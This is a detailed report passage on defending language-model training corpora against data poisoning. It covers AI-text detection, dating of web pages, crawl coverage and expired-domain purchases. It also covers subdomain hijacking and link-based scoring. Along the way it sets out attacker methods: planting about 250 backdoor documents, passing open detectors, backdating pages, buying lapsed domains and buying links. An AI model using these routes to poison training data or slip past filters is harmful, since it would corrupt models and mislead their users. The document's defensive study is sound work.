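Detecting machine-written text is a narrower problem than naming an author, because there are only two or three possible answers. In the largest test on crawled pages, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (October 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026.

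They aimed to draw 20,000 domains from each snapshot and then sampled pages within each domain. Before drawing, they sorted the domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with many links from other well-linked sites. The top tier holds only about 900 domains, so they took all of them. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of extracted text and reweighted the results to match the whole crawl.

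Two detectors scored the sample. Pangram's open model, trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing, scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable the words are to a pair of language models, scored the pages that contained English.

Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that is machine-written. If a detector flags a share *f* of all pages, wrongly flags a share *e* of human pages and catches a share *s* of machine pages, then the true share is

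(*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

For example, if *e* is 4.5%, *s* is 72%, and a detector flags 25% of pages, the true share is about 30%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate Bayesian version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page. They estimated *e* largely from crawls made before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a false alarm, and *s* from collections of text of known origin.

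The estimated share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text was close to zero before 2022 and reached about 24% by August 2026. Since January 2025 it has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It varies greatly by kind of page:

| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Estimated share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| Most central tier of domains | 11.6% |
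| Least central tier | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| Other languages only | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The two least central tiers, which include small businesses, local clubs and personal sites, account for about four fifths of the growth since 2021. Language and page length do not explain most of the gaps between domain categories. When the team gave every category the same mix of languages, lengths and tiers, the gap between .com and .gov narrowed only from 23.6 to 18.9 percentage points.

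The overall 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, is narrower than it should be. According to the fitted model, Binoculars performs at roughly chance level on real web pages, so the estimates depend mostly on the Pangram detector. The test collections contain no text from models newer than 2025, and if a detector had become worse at spotting the newest models, the effect would look the same in the data as slower growth in AI text. In a collection that lacks French, Spanish and Japanese, the Pangram model caught only 36% of non-English machine-written texts. Still, the rise in AI text from almost nothing to a large share of the crawl is far too big for these problems to put it in doubt.

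Errors matter much more when a corpus builder has to judge individual pages. The researchers had set the Pangram model to flag 1% of human text in its test collections. On pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language, apparently in part because of site templates. If those rates still hold and the detector catches 72% of machine text, humans wrote about one in nine of the flagged English-only pages and about six in ten of the flagged mixed-language pages.

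A better detector, such as Pangram's commercial model, would help. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same early crawls, but Pangram charges by the word, and the researchers could afford to use it only to check their method.

### Why "machine-written" is a poor test for poison

The estimated quarter of the crawl that contains AI text includes pages written with no intent to harm a language model, such as a hairdresser's page drafted by a chatbot, and may include essays that their authors had a model polish. If 24% of the 443 million documents in two of FineWeb's monthly crawls contained AI text, that would be 106 million documents. Even if a machine had written all 250 of an attacker's documents, they would make up only about one in 425,000 of those.

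Filtering would still make an attack somewhat harder. A detector that caught 72% of poisoned documents would leave 70 out of 250, and attacks with 100 failed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The attacker would need to publish about 900 to end up with 250. But the attacker can also run an open detector and publish only the documents that pass, or write them by hand. The 72% figure comes from ordinary AI prose, and the detection rate might be quite different for documents containing a trigger and gibberish.

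Machine authorship is just as weak a guide to truth. A program that turns correct rainfall data into sentences produces true ones, and people wrote falsehoods on the web for decades without help from machines. Visokay and colleagues raise another concern about machine text, that future models may come to write less like people and more like earlier models. A builder who shares that concern might limit the amount of machine text to keep the corpus varied, without treating the pages as hostile or false.

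The study can also miss short comments. It excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and scores a long comment thread as one document, so a single planted comment could easily have too little effect on the thread's score to be noticed.

### What honest writers would pay

False accusations are already a problem. Visokay and colleagues report that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist had found that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the review had not reached a conclusion when they wrote. If a training pipeline dropped a page because a detector flagged it, the writer would never learn of the accusation.

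Credentials avoid that guesswork but put pressure on people who lack them. Adler and colleagues warn that readers may discount unverified speech or even label it disinformation, and that a hostile government could silence critics by denying them credentials. They also cite an economic argument that when honest parties can easily prove something about themselves, most of them do, and everyone else begins to look suspicious. Even a voluntary scheme can therefore leave anonymous writers worse off.

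Many people could not join such systems. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Biometric systems avoid the paperwork but raise other objections. Ferreira and do Carmo (2025), in *I sold my iris; now what?*, reported that selling iris data had become a regular topic of conversation in São Paulo. World has met resistance from regulators in Brazil, Spain, Kenya, South Korea and elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. If model builders favoured text with credentials, their models would learn less from people these systems exclude.

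Defenders of credentials reasonably reply to concerns about anonymity that a writer can prove something without giving a name. Adler and colleagues designed personhood credentials for this purpose, and they recommend several issuers so that no single government or company decides who counts as a person. An organisation can also vouch for the work in the writer's place. The CAWG draft gives the example of a human rights group that verifies protest footage, then removes the name of the woman who filmed it before publishing. A newspaper could do the same for an anonymous columnist, and the builder would need to trust only the newspaper.

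But a personhood credential doesn't stop websites from tracking people by other means, and the results of Lermen, Paleka and colleagues suggest that the writing itself will often reveal its author. Unlinkability also means that a corpus builder can remove what a bad writer posted on one site but has no way to find the rest. With a signed source, the builder could remove everything.

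## Establishing when a page was written

A corpus builder who cannot identify a page's author may still be able to establish when the page was written. Text that existed before anyone had a reason to poison a model is fairly safe. Its age is hard to prove, however, because most of the dates on a web page come from whoever runs the site.

| Evidence | Who controls it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
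| Date printed on the page, in its markup or in its address | The site | The date the operator chose to give |
| Sitemap (a file listing a site's pages, often with dates) | The site | The same |
| Last-Modified header | The site's server | Often just when the server built the page |
| Copy in a web archive | The archive | The text existed by that day |
| First appearance in a crawl | The crawl's operator | The text existed by that day |
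| Signed timestamp | A time-stamping authority | This exact text existed by that time |

### Dates from the site

The open-source tool htmldate looks for a date in the tags in the page's head, then in date elements elsewhere in the HTML, and finally in any text that resembles a date. htmldate's *Evaluation* reports its developers' June 2026 test of six tools on 1,000 pages. In its thorough mode, htmldate returned the right day for 90.3% of the pages, while the other five tools did so for between 54% and 68%. *From htmldate*, in the documentation of the rival tool turbohtml, reports 89% for htmldate and 85% for turbohtml on 200 news pages from one of htmldate's test sets.

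The 1,000 pages, most of them German, all had a date that a person could clearly identify. On other pages, the tool's extensive search may return a guess. With that search on, the tool gives Creative Commons' "about" page a date in August 2017; with it off, the tool finds no date. If the tool finds only a year and the user wants a full date, it fills in 1 January.

These tests measure only how well a program reads the date on a page, so they count a false date on a backdated page as a correct answer.

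The Last-Modified header, in which a server can state when a page last changed, is even less informative. In *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, Thompson (2024) found the header in about 17% of successful responses. Thompson compared it with the fetch time for 7.4 million pages from a 2023 crawl. The two times matched to the second for 53% of the pages and were within three seconds for 70%, which suggests that the servers generated those pages on request. Only about 2% of all responses in the sample had a header date from before 2023. Operators can also set the header to any value.

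### Dates from outsiders

Like a crawl's fetch time, an archive's capture date shows only the latest date a page could have been written. *Focused Crawl of Web Archives to Build Event Collections* (2018) notes that archives commonly capture pages quite some time after publication. The paper therefore tried to find a publication date on the archived page, which again depends on the site reporting its dates accurately.

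Another approach is to use the date a page was first seen as an estimate of when it was written. *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013) used search engines' crawl dates this way, on the grounds that search engines usually discover a new page soon after it appears. This is reasonable for a news article that other sites link to, but crawlers may take years to find a page without incoming links.

A lower bound on when a page was written has to come from the text itself. For example, a page that reports an election result cannot have been written before the votes were counted. An attacker who backdates a page can avoid such references.

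Signed timestamps give the most exact upper bound on when a page was written. The publisher's software computes a hash and sends it to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together without needing to see the text. C2PA calls this "proof of existence" and strongly recommends getting a timestamp at the moment of signing, so that a checker can still accept the signature after the certificate has expired. A manifest may also include the time of an edit, but the signer supplies it, so it is no more independent than a date printed on the page.

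An attacker cannot obtain a 2016 timestamp in 2025 without the timestamping authority's help or its stolen key, but can obtain a genuine 2025 timestamp and wait for it to age. Archive copies have the same weakness, since a poisoned page that an archive stores today will have a genuine ten-year record in 2036.

### When earlier crawls lack a page

If a page is missing from every earlier crawl, it may be new, or the crawlers may have missed it. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, worked out how to estimate the chance of a miss from the crawls alone. In their model, each crawl captures a random share *c* of the available addresses, and a share α of addresses survives from one year to the next. The share of one crawl's addresses that appear again in a crawl *t* years later is then

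*c* × α^*t*.

They fitted this curve to 15 crawls of German university websites made between 2013 and 2021. The best fit was *c* = 0.46 and α = 0.73, so each crawl captured less than half of the pages the crawler could reach, and about 27% of the addresses were replaced each year.

Common Crawl covers domains much better than individual pages. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) estimate that one crawl reaches about 78% of the domains in its pool, and that a stable core of about 40% appears in every crawl. They point out that a page that returns after a long absence looks the same in the data as a new page at the old address.

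For individual pages, Thompson reports that the addresses in a 2019 crawl and a 2023 crawl overlapped by less than 0.4%. If addresses across the web turn over as fast as those of German universities, the formula above gives a coverage of roughly 3% of pages per crawl. The real figure may be higher, because Common Crawl deliberately varies its sample over time, so it revisits fewer pages than a random sample would.

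Many pages in a crawl have addresses that Common Crawl has never visited before. They made up 1.4 billion of the 2.64 billion pages in one crawl in late 2020, and 1 billion of 3.15 billion in mid-2021.

### A page dated 2016

Suppose a page has a printed date of May 2016 and a domain registered in 2012, and Common Crawl first captured the page in March 2025. The capture shows that the text existed by March 2025. The registration adds little, since a text can be older than the site it appears on and domains can change owners. The outside evidence is compatible with any year from 2012 to 2025, and only the site's printed date supports 2016 specifically.

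If 50 earlier crawls each had an independent 3% chance of capturing the page, they would all have missed a genuine 2016 page with probability 0.97^50, or about 22%, and would certainly have missed a page written in early 2025. The late first sighting therefore multiplies the odds that the page is backdated by 1/0.22, or about 4.6. If one in 1,000 pages with old dates is backdated, the odds for this page rise to about 1 to 220. A builder who dropped all such pages would lose more than 200 genuine pages for every backdated one.

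The site's other pages can make the absence more informative. If each crawl captured half of the site's other posts from 2016, it is very unlikely that 50 crawls all missed this one by chance. A 2018 copy of the site's index that lists every 2016 post except this one would be even stronger evidence. But a redesign that gave old articles new addresses could also explain the missing captures, so the builder should search earlier crawls for the text as well as the address. If a 2017 archive copy contains the same text, the printed date is wrong by at most about a year.

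### Archives that change or have gaps

An archived page may look different in a browser from the page the archive originally stored. In *Rewriting History* (2017), Lerner, Kohno and Roesner demonstrated attacks on the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages. Archived pages often need scripts or images from other sites. If one of these files was never archived, the browser may load it from the live web or from a capture made years later. Whoever controls the missing file's domain today can supply a script that changes how the old page appears, without breaking into the archive. This may mislead a researcher who checks a suspicious date in a browser, but it doesn't affect a builder who reads the stored HTML without running scripts.

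Gaps in web archives are more common than tampering. According to the Internet Archive's analysis, the Wayback Machine holds only about 15% of the pages in a Pew Research Center sample that had vanished from the web.

News publishers have been adding to the gaps since 2025 because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive. In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) examined sites' robots.txt files, which tell crawlers what they may fetch. In January 2026, 241 news sites disallowed at least one bot that the reporters associated with the Internet Archive. By May, 382 sites did, of which 342 were local outlets and 93% were in the United States. Part of the increase is because the reporters checked more sites and added bot names. The Wayback Machine's director says that it does not use one of the bots on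 their list, so some of these sites may be blocking less than they intend to.

Crawlers can ignore a robots.txt file, but the New York Times also blocks the Internet Archive's crawlers at its servers, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. The Guardian still lets its landing pages appear in the Wayback Machine. No publisher confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company had taken its articles from there.

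In a separate decline that began earlier, the number of snapshots the Wayback Machine showed for 100 major news homepages fell 87%, from 1.2 million for the first four and a half months of 2025 to 148,628 for the next four and a half. The cause was unclear when Gizmodo reported the figures.

Established newspapers are giving up independent evidence of their pages' dates, while attackers have good reason to allow the archive's crawler. If a corpus builder favoured pages with archive copies, that rule would increasingly favour attackers over established newspapers.

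### Training only on text captured before a cutoff

A corpus builder can avoid relying on printed dates by using only copies that a crawler stored before a chosen day. With a cutoff of January 2022, nothing an attacker wrote later could enter the corpus, whatever date it carried. The cutoff would also exclude nearly all AI-generated text, since Visokay and colleagues found almost none before 2022. The cutoff is easy to apply because Common Crawl keeps its old crawls and FineWeb records the fetch time of each page. However, the builder has to use the stored copy, because fetching an old address again returns whatever the site serves there now.

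A cutoff doesn't exclude poison that was already online. Attackers had less reason to plant any in 2021, but that is less reassuring each time the builder moves the cutoff forward. Some builders might prefer a rolling delay, which makes text eligible a year after its capture. An attacker would then have to plan a year ahead, which is a modest obstacle. The delay would help more if somebody spent that year looking for bad pages.

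A builder who leaves out crawls made after a cutoff loses a lot of fresh text. At the turnover rate of German university sites, about 61% of the addresses online today did not exist three years ago. If Common Crawl still finds new addresses at the rate it did in 2020 and 2021, each omitted crawl contains a billion or more new addresses. That count overstates the loss somewhat, because a newly discovered page may hold old text. But the lost text includes all news since the cutoff and the documentation of all new software, which users of a language model are likely to ask about.

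A builder could take most of the corpus from before the cutoff and add a small amount of recent text. The recent text would need careful checking, since 250 documents were enough for the simplest backdoor.

### Comparing snapshots of the same page

Comparing an old copy of a page with a newer one is more selective. The builder extracts the text of both copies with the same program, matches their paragraphs, and keeps only those that appear in both, or sends the additions for closer inspection. This catches text added later to an established page, such as a comment or a paragraph inserted by a hacker, as well as cases where an attacker keeps an old address and replaces everything on the page.

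A program can find a page's earlier captures through Common Crawl's index, which Thompson describes. The index lists the address, fetch time, hash and storage position of every page, so the program can download only the records it needs. The index takes up less than 200 gigabytes per crawl, compared with up to 100 terabytes for the pages themselves.

The hashes can't be used for the comparison itself, because a changed advertisement or a visible clock is enough to alter a page's hash. In Common Crawl's statistics, the estimated overlap in identical content between monthly crawls is only about 1%, roughly the same as the error in the estimate, partly because of such changes and partly because the crawls visit different pages. The builder has to compare the extracted paragraphs instead and tolerate small differences.

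Many pages have no earlier copy. Fewer than 1% of the addresses in Thompson's 2023 crawl were also in the 2019 one. Searching all earlier crawls finds many more matches. Based on the counts of new addresses, about 47% of the pages in the late 2020 crawl and about 68% of those in the mid-2021 crawl had an earlier capture. The builder must either accept the remaining pages unchecked, which lets an attacker avoid the check by publishing on a new page, or drop them and lose a third to a half of the crawl.

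Even where two copies exist, the method treats honest updates, such as a correction to a medical article or a new section of a software manual, the same way as attacks. It also misses malicious text posted before the older snapshot. Using the oldest available copy therefore gives the best protection, but discards the most honest updates.

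## Domain age and the purchase of expired domains

When a page has no earlier snapshot to compare against, its domain may still have a history. Security products often block domains that are only days old and trust those that are years old. A corpus builder could similarly exclude young domains or give more weight to old ones.

### Where domain age comes from

Crawl records don't include a domain's age, so the builder has to look it up. The most authoritative source is the registry, the organisation that runs a top-level domain such as .com. The domain's registration date there is available through WHOIS, an old lookup service, or RDAP, the newer protocol. RDAP gives only the start of the current registration. If a domain lapsed in 2019 and someone else registered it in 2024, RDAP gives 2024 and doesn't show that there was an earlier owner.

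Other records show when a name was in use. Many registries publish zone files, which are daily lists of the active names under a top-level domain. Passive DNS services collect the lookups that turn names into network addresses, and can report when a name first appeared in their data. Certificate transparency logs are public lists of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections, with host names and dates. *DarkDNS* (2024) searches these logs for domains missing from the latest zone files, then checks their registration dates through RDAP. This can reveal domains that exist too briefly to appear in a daily list, but only if someone obtained a certificate for them.

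A 2012 entry in any of these records proves that the name existed then, perhaps under a different owner. RDAP describes only the current registration, which limits its use with old crawls. If a page was captured in 2021 and its domain's registration date is 2024, the current owner's history is irrelevant to that page.

### Why security systems distrust new domains

Criminals replace their domains often because blocklists soon add each one. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, analysed 1.52 million domains that first appeared on VirusTotal between January and May 2026. VirusTotal checks files and web addresses with many security scanners, and at least five had flagged each of these domains. Among the domains that attackers had apparently registered themselves, the median age when first seen was 60 days, and 29.9% were at most a week old.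 Attackers also register domains in bulk, with the largest batch containing 2,168 domains from one registrar on one day.

The study classed almost every malicious domain at least three years old as a legitimate site that attackers had compromised, so it could not detect attackers who had registered a domain and waited that long to use it. With those domains included, about a fifth of the malicious domains with a known registration date were more than 13 months old.

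Estimates of how many new domains are harmful vary widely. *Strategically Aged Domain Detection* (Liu, Li and Xu, 2021) reports that 1.27% of newly registered domains are malicious. Infoblox (2025) classified 25.1% of 100.8 million newly observed domains as "malicious or suspicious", a much broader category. Both figures come from companies that sell protection against such domains. At the lower rate, a ban on all new domains would block about 78 harmless ones for every malicious one. Liu and colleagues' employer, Palo Alto Networks, advises customers to block new domains for only 32 days, which limits the harm to honest owners.

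DNS reputation systems try to be more selective by combining age with other evidence. *DomainDynamics* (2024) describes a system that tracks changes in a domain's registration, DNS and certificate records. Another, *MANTIS* (2025), uses passive DNS to find suspicious domains on hosting infrastructure with a poor reputation. Its developers followed a sample of the domains it had predicted to be malicious. After 60 days, 82.3% of them had been flagged by at least one VirusTotal scanner, and the developers' own checks had found 12 false positives.

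One scanner's verdict is a fairly weak test, and these results cover only domains that MANTIS had already flagged. A corpus builder would also need to know how often such a system flags legitimate domains. Suppose a system catches 90% of malicious domains and flags 1% of legitimate ones. If 1.27% of 100,000 new domains were malicious, it would flag about 1,140 malicious domains and 990 legitimate ones.

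The bigger problem is that these systems look for phishing, malware and scams. A page of poisoned text doesn't have to harm its visitors, or even have human visitors, so a scanner may find nothing wrong with it. Its domain can then grow old without ever appearing on a blocklist. A corpus builder would still lose little by imposing a 32-day delay, since a later crawl can pick up the legitimate new sites, but the delay would stop only attackers who are unwilling to wait.

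### The expired-domain experiment

An attacker who doesn't want to wait can buy a domain that somebody else has let lapse. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested this on ten image datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Such a dataset is mostly a list of image addresses, usually with captions, and users have to download the images from the original sites. The buyer of a lapsed domain can therefore replace an image after the dataset's makers have listed it. The paper calls this split-view poisoning because the makers and later users see different content at the same address.

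To find expired domains, the researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in the indexes, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups reported that it did not exist, and as buyable if at least one registrar also offered it for sale. They excluded domains owned by squatters, who buy domains hoping to resell them, because buying from them is often slow and expensive.

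The researchers then ranked the buyable domains by the number of listed images per dollar and added up the cost from the top of the list. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Because COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, a buyer could already have controlled 0.1% of its images on the day it was released, for less than $1,000 in total.

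The team bought six domains from each dataset, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged requests to them for a year. The domains received about 15 million requests a month. To separate dataset downloads from other traffic, the team counted only network addresses that requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on the purchased domains, including at least one from each of the six. At least half of an address's requests to the team's domains also had to be for images in that dataset. By this strict count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The team returned only error messages and offered to give the domains back to their former owners, but none got in touch.

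In a separate test, the researchers replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. Replacing 1,000 images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model misclassify the chosen picture in 60% of cases.

They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. In one dataset for which they had the original images, they searched for domains that had changed both owner and content. The only match belonged to a domain squatter, whose server returned an advertisement for every image request.

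### What carries over from images to text

The $60 attack works against a dataset builder who downloads pages again from a list of old URLs, but not against one who uses the copies stored by Common Crawl.

Carlini and colleagues recommended that dataset makers publish a hash of every image, so that downloaders can discard any image that has changed. Six of the datasets adopted this. The check stops substitution but also discards many images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

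For crawled text, a hash can show that nobody altered a page after the crawler stored it. If a domain's new owner wrote the page before the crawler arrived, the hash will match the attacker's text perfectly. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that general web crawls are harder to protect because there is no trusted earlier version to compare with, and an honest page can change by any amount between visits. In their words, any notion of which domains to trust is "ad-hoc at best". (They also describe an attack on Wikipedia snapshots that requires no domain purchase.)

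Someone who buys the domain of a lapsed text site gets its old first-seen date and any links that still point to it, and can put new text at addresses the crawler already has on record. One domain can hold all 250 documents of a simple backdoor attack, but the crawler may not collect enough of them. Common Crawl captured only 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze during the months that FineWeb covers. At that rate, an attacker would need five or six such sites, even if the pages passed the filters as easily as the rebuilt tarpit's did.

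### Buying, waiting and hijacking

A lapsed domain under a generic ending such as .com usually goes through about 80 days of grace periods before the registry deletes it. Specialised buyers called dropcatchers try to register desirable names the moment they become free. Registering a deleted domain starts a new registration, so its official age returns to zero. A buyer who gets the domain from its owner, or through an auction before deletion, keeps the original registration date.

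A lapsed .com name that nobody else wants costs the ordinary registration fee, typically $10 to $15 a year. Sellers ask more for names with a good history or many incoming links, and there is no standard price. Names used only briefly can cost far less because a registrar can cancel a new registration within about five days. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) cites a cost of as little as $0.10 per name for domains discarded this way. Such names would be of little use for poisoning a corpus unless the crawler visited during those few days.

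Buyers can also acquire a good reputation by buying the organisation that holds it. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues mention a recent case in which an attacker bought the company behind a WordPress plugin with more than 20,000 active installations, then released new versions containing a backdoor.

An attacker can register a domain and let it age for only the annual fee. At $12 a year, holding ten domains for three years would cost $360. The spies behind the SolarWinds attack, who hid malicious code in a software company's updates, registered their control domain in 2018 and barely used it for two years. Liu and colleagues built a detector that flags domains whose traffic suddenly jumps after months or years of near silence. It found about 26,000 a day in September 2021, and 3.8% of the flagged domains were malicious, three times the rate for new domains. The detector selected only domains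 with a suspicious jump in traffic, so this result doesn't show that old domains in general are more dangerous. A poisoned site could avoid that jump, since it needs only a few visits from a crawler.

An attacker who hijacks an abandoned subdomain gains the age and reputation of an institution's domain without buying it. Suppose a university hosts a project site with a cloud provider and adds a DNS record that points a subdomain to it. When the project ends, the university closes the cloud account but forgets to delete the record. If the provider lets other customers reuse the old cloud name, anyone can open an account, claim that name and publish on the university's subdomain.

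In February 2025, a group that Infoblox researchers Portal and Burton call Hazy Hawk took over a subdomain of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC had abandoned a test site on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the group created a new site with the same name. Hundreds of addresses on the subdomain soon appeared in search results, some of them advertising pornography. The group had been taking over subdomains of governments, universities and large companies since at least December 2023.

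Some of the hijacked sites displayed copies of pages from other organisations, such as the New York Times, probably to fool crawlers. Visitors who followed the links through a VPN saw a page reporting an anonymous proxy, while those on a home connection ended up at a scam. The text a crawler stores may therefore differ from what readers see.

In a similar case that came to light in April 2026, the security consultant Alex Shakhov found 34 hijacked university subdomains, including some at MIT, Harvard and Stanford, according to EdScoop's *Threat actor hijacked subdomains at 30+ major universities, researcher found*. Google had indexed spam hosted on them.

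Many more subdomains are open to the same attack. For *DANGLEGEDDON* (2026), the security company Silent Push examined 12,500 domains belonging to organisations that permit such testing. It found 16,000 subdomains with abandoned records and automated the takeover of 4,000 of them. Cloud providers' safeguards protected another 5,000. Silent Push sells a service that finds these records, and its sample may not be typical, but the test shows that subdomains can be taken over in large numbers.

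Hijackers have so far mostly wanted search traffic. According to *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024), 75% of the abuse of hijacked cloud resources was spam meant to manipulate search rankings. None of these cases is known to have targeted a training corpus, but the hijackers already produce pages for crawlers to collect, and someone could use the same method to poison a model.

### Detecting a change of owner

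A corpus builder could respond by resetting a domain's age to zero whenever its owner changes. This works best when someone registers a lapsed name after deletion, because the registration date changes too. Other ways of getting an old name leave weaker traces:

| How the attacker gets the name | Registration date | Other possible traces |
|---|---|---|
| Registers it after deletion | New | A gap in zone files and DNS lookups |
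| Buys it before deletion | Unchanged | A new registrar, host or name server |
| Buys the company that owns it | Unchanged | Perhaps none |
| Registers it and waits | Genuine | Little content or traffic for years |
| Hijacks an abandoned subdomain | Unchanged | New content or a new certificate |

Thottungal Valapu and colleagues reconstruct ownership periods by combining RDAP, zone files and daily DNS scans. If a name disappears from its zone file for at least 80 days, they normally infer that the old registration ended. When a dropcatcher re-registers the name, the gap is much shorter, so the method depends on RDAP for the new registration date. Some registries have no RDAP service, and others, including Germany's, omit the date. The WHOIS data that Mashood and Nabeel used also lacked a usable creation date for about a tenth of the domains.

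This method misses sales that don't involve a new registration. A change in the owner's name would reveal them, but registries have hidden most names since the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect, and many owners also use privacy services. Nobody has measured what share of ownership changes the method misses. Its developers are seeking the full registration history of a major top-level domain to check their results.

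Checks for changes of ownership can also raise false alarms. When Carlini and colleagues compared exact image hashes, two more domains appeared to have changed hands. In both cases the original owner had briefly let the name lapse, and the hashes differed only because the site had re-encoded its images. Hosting companies and name servers also change for ordinary reasons, so resetting a domain's age after every technical change would penalise many legitimate sites.

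A builder who checks domain ownership only once will miss later changes. Maven Central, a public store of Java software, lets people publish under a domain-based name after they prove control of the domain, and never checks again. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that for 15.2% of Maven Central's 31,853 domain-based names, the original domain registration had ended. In 214 of those cases, someone published software after the domain had been registered again. A list of trusted web domains would go out of date in the same way, though perhaps at a different speed.

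Trusting a domain only for a particular period would be safer. If a newspaper's domain lapsed in 2023, a dataset builder could keep the pages captured before then and treat later ones as coming from a new site. The builder would also have to score each host separately, because hijackers published on a CDC subdomain while the CDC kept control of its main website. Even that would not reliably catch a takeover, since the institution's registration and DNS records can stay unchanged.

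## Scoring sites by links and by expert ratings

Link-based scores use the links a site receives from other sites to estimate whether people think it is worth reading, which the domain's age and ownership don't show. Expert ratings come from journalists and fact-checkers who have examined the site themselves. Both give a corpus builder numbers for sorting domains, and some experiments have sampled training text based on them.

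### PageRank, harmonic centrality and TrustRank

In a hypothetical web of four sites, a university links to a newspaper, and the newspaper links to the university and to a blog. The blog and an attacker's new site both link to the newspaper. No site links to the attacker's site.

PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page introduced in 1998 for the search engine that became Google, imagines a reader who clicks at random. From any site, the reader follows one of its links 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a site picked at random. A site's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends there:

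PageRank(*v*) = 0.15 / *n* + 0.85 × Σ PageRank(*u*) / *L*(*u*)

Here *n* is the number of sites, the sum covers every site *u* that links to *v*, and *L*(*u*) is the number of sites that *u* links to. A program starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. The newspaper's final score is 0.480. The attacker's site has no incoming links, so its score comes only from random jumps and is 0.15 / 4 = 0.0375.

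Harmonic centrality measures how easily readers can reach a site from all the others. Every other site adds 1 divided by the number of links on the shortest path from it to the site being scored. The university scores 2, because the newspaper is one link away and adds 1, while the blog and the attacker are two links away and add a half each. Common Crawl publishes both scores for the domains in its link graphs. It also uses harmonic centrality to help decide how much of each domain to crawl, so it may collect more of an attacker's pages if the attacker's domain has a higher score.

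Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed TrustRank in 2004 to fight search spam. It is a version of PageRank in which the random jumps go only to seed sites that a person has checked. Trust spreads outward from the seeds along the links, and a site that can't be reached from a seed by following links scores zero. The researchers used fewer than 200 seeds for a graph of about 31 million sites. In the small example, the university is the only seed.

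| Site | PageRank | Harmonic centrality | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 0.480 | 3 | 0.459 |
| University | 0.241 | 2 | 0.345 |
| Blog | 0.241 | 2 | 0.195 |
| Attacker | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker, after adding ten sites that link to it | 0.102 | 10 | 0 |
| Attacker, after buying one link from the blog instead | 0.131 | 1.83 | 0.076 |

### What a bought link does

The attacker's cheapest option is a link farm, a group of sites that exist only to link to another one. In the example, each of the ten farm sites gets its share of the random jumps and passes 85% of it to the attacker's main site. This nearly triples the main site's PageRank. Its harmonic centrality rises to 10, the highest in the enlarged web, where the newspaper has 8. Its TrustRank stays at zero because no link leads from the university, the newspaper or the blog into the farm.

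Counting links between registered domains instead of hosts makes link farms more expensive, since the owner of one domain can create any number of hosts for free. But ten ordinary .com names cost only $100 to $150 a year.

Buying a link also defeats TrustRank. If the attacker pays the blogger for a link, the blog has two outgoing links and passes half of 85% of its score along each. The blog's own PageRank is then 0.220, so the attacker's is

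0.0375 + 0.85 × 0.220 / 2 = 0.131.

The attacker also receives trust that passed from the university through the newspaper and the blog, although neither the university nor the newspaper has linked to the attacker.

On the real web, a seller usually links to many sites. A blog that links to 50 sites passes only 1.7% of its PageRank or TrustRank to each. Harmonic centrality isn't diluted this way. If most sites can reach the seller in three links, they can reach the buyer in at most four, so the buyer gets at least about three quarters of the seller's score, however many other sites the seller links to.

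Search engine companies ask site owners to mark paid links in the HTML so that the search engine can discount them, but an attacker will want an unmarked link. Attackers can also get links without a willing seller, by buying a lapsed domain that other sites still link to or by hijacking a university's subdomain. One defence is to run TrustRank backwards from known bad sites, so that sites linking to them lose trust. This penalises link sellers, but only after somebody has identified one of their customers.

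### How experts rate news sites

The company NewsGuard scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. It classes a score below 60 as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check rates factual reporting on a 10-point scale, where higher is worse, and describes sites at 7 or above as "low" or "very low". *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* used both ratings so that its results would not depend on one organisation's definition of unreliable.

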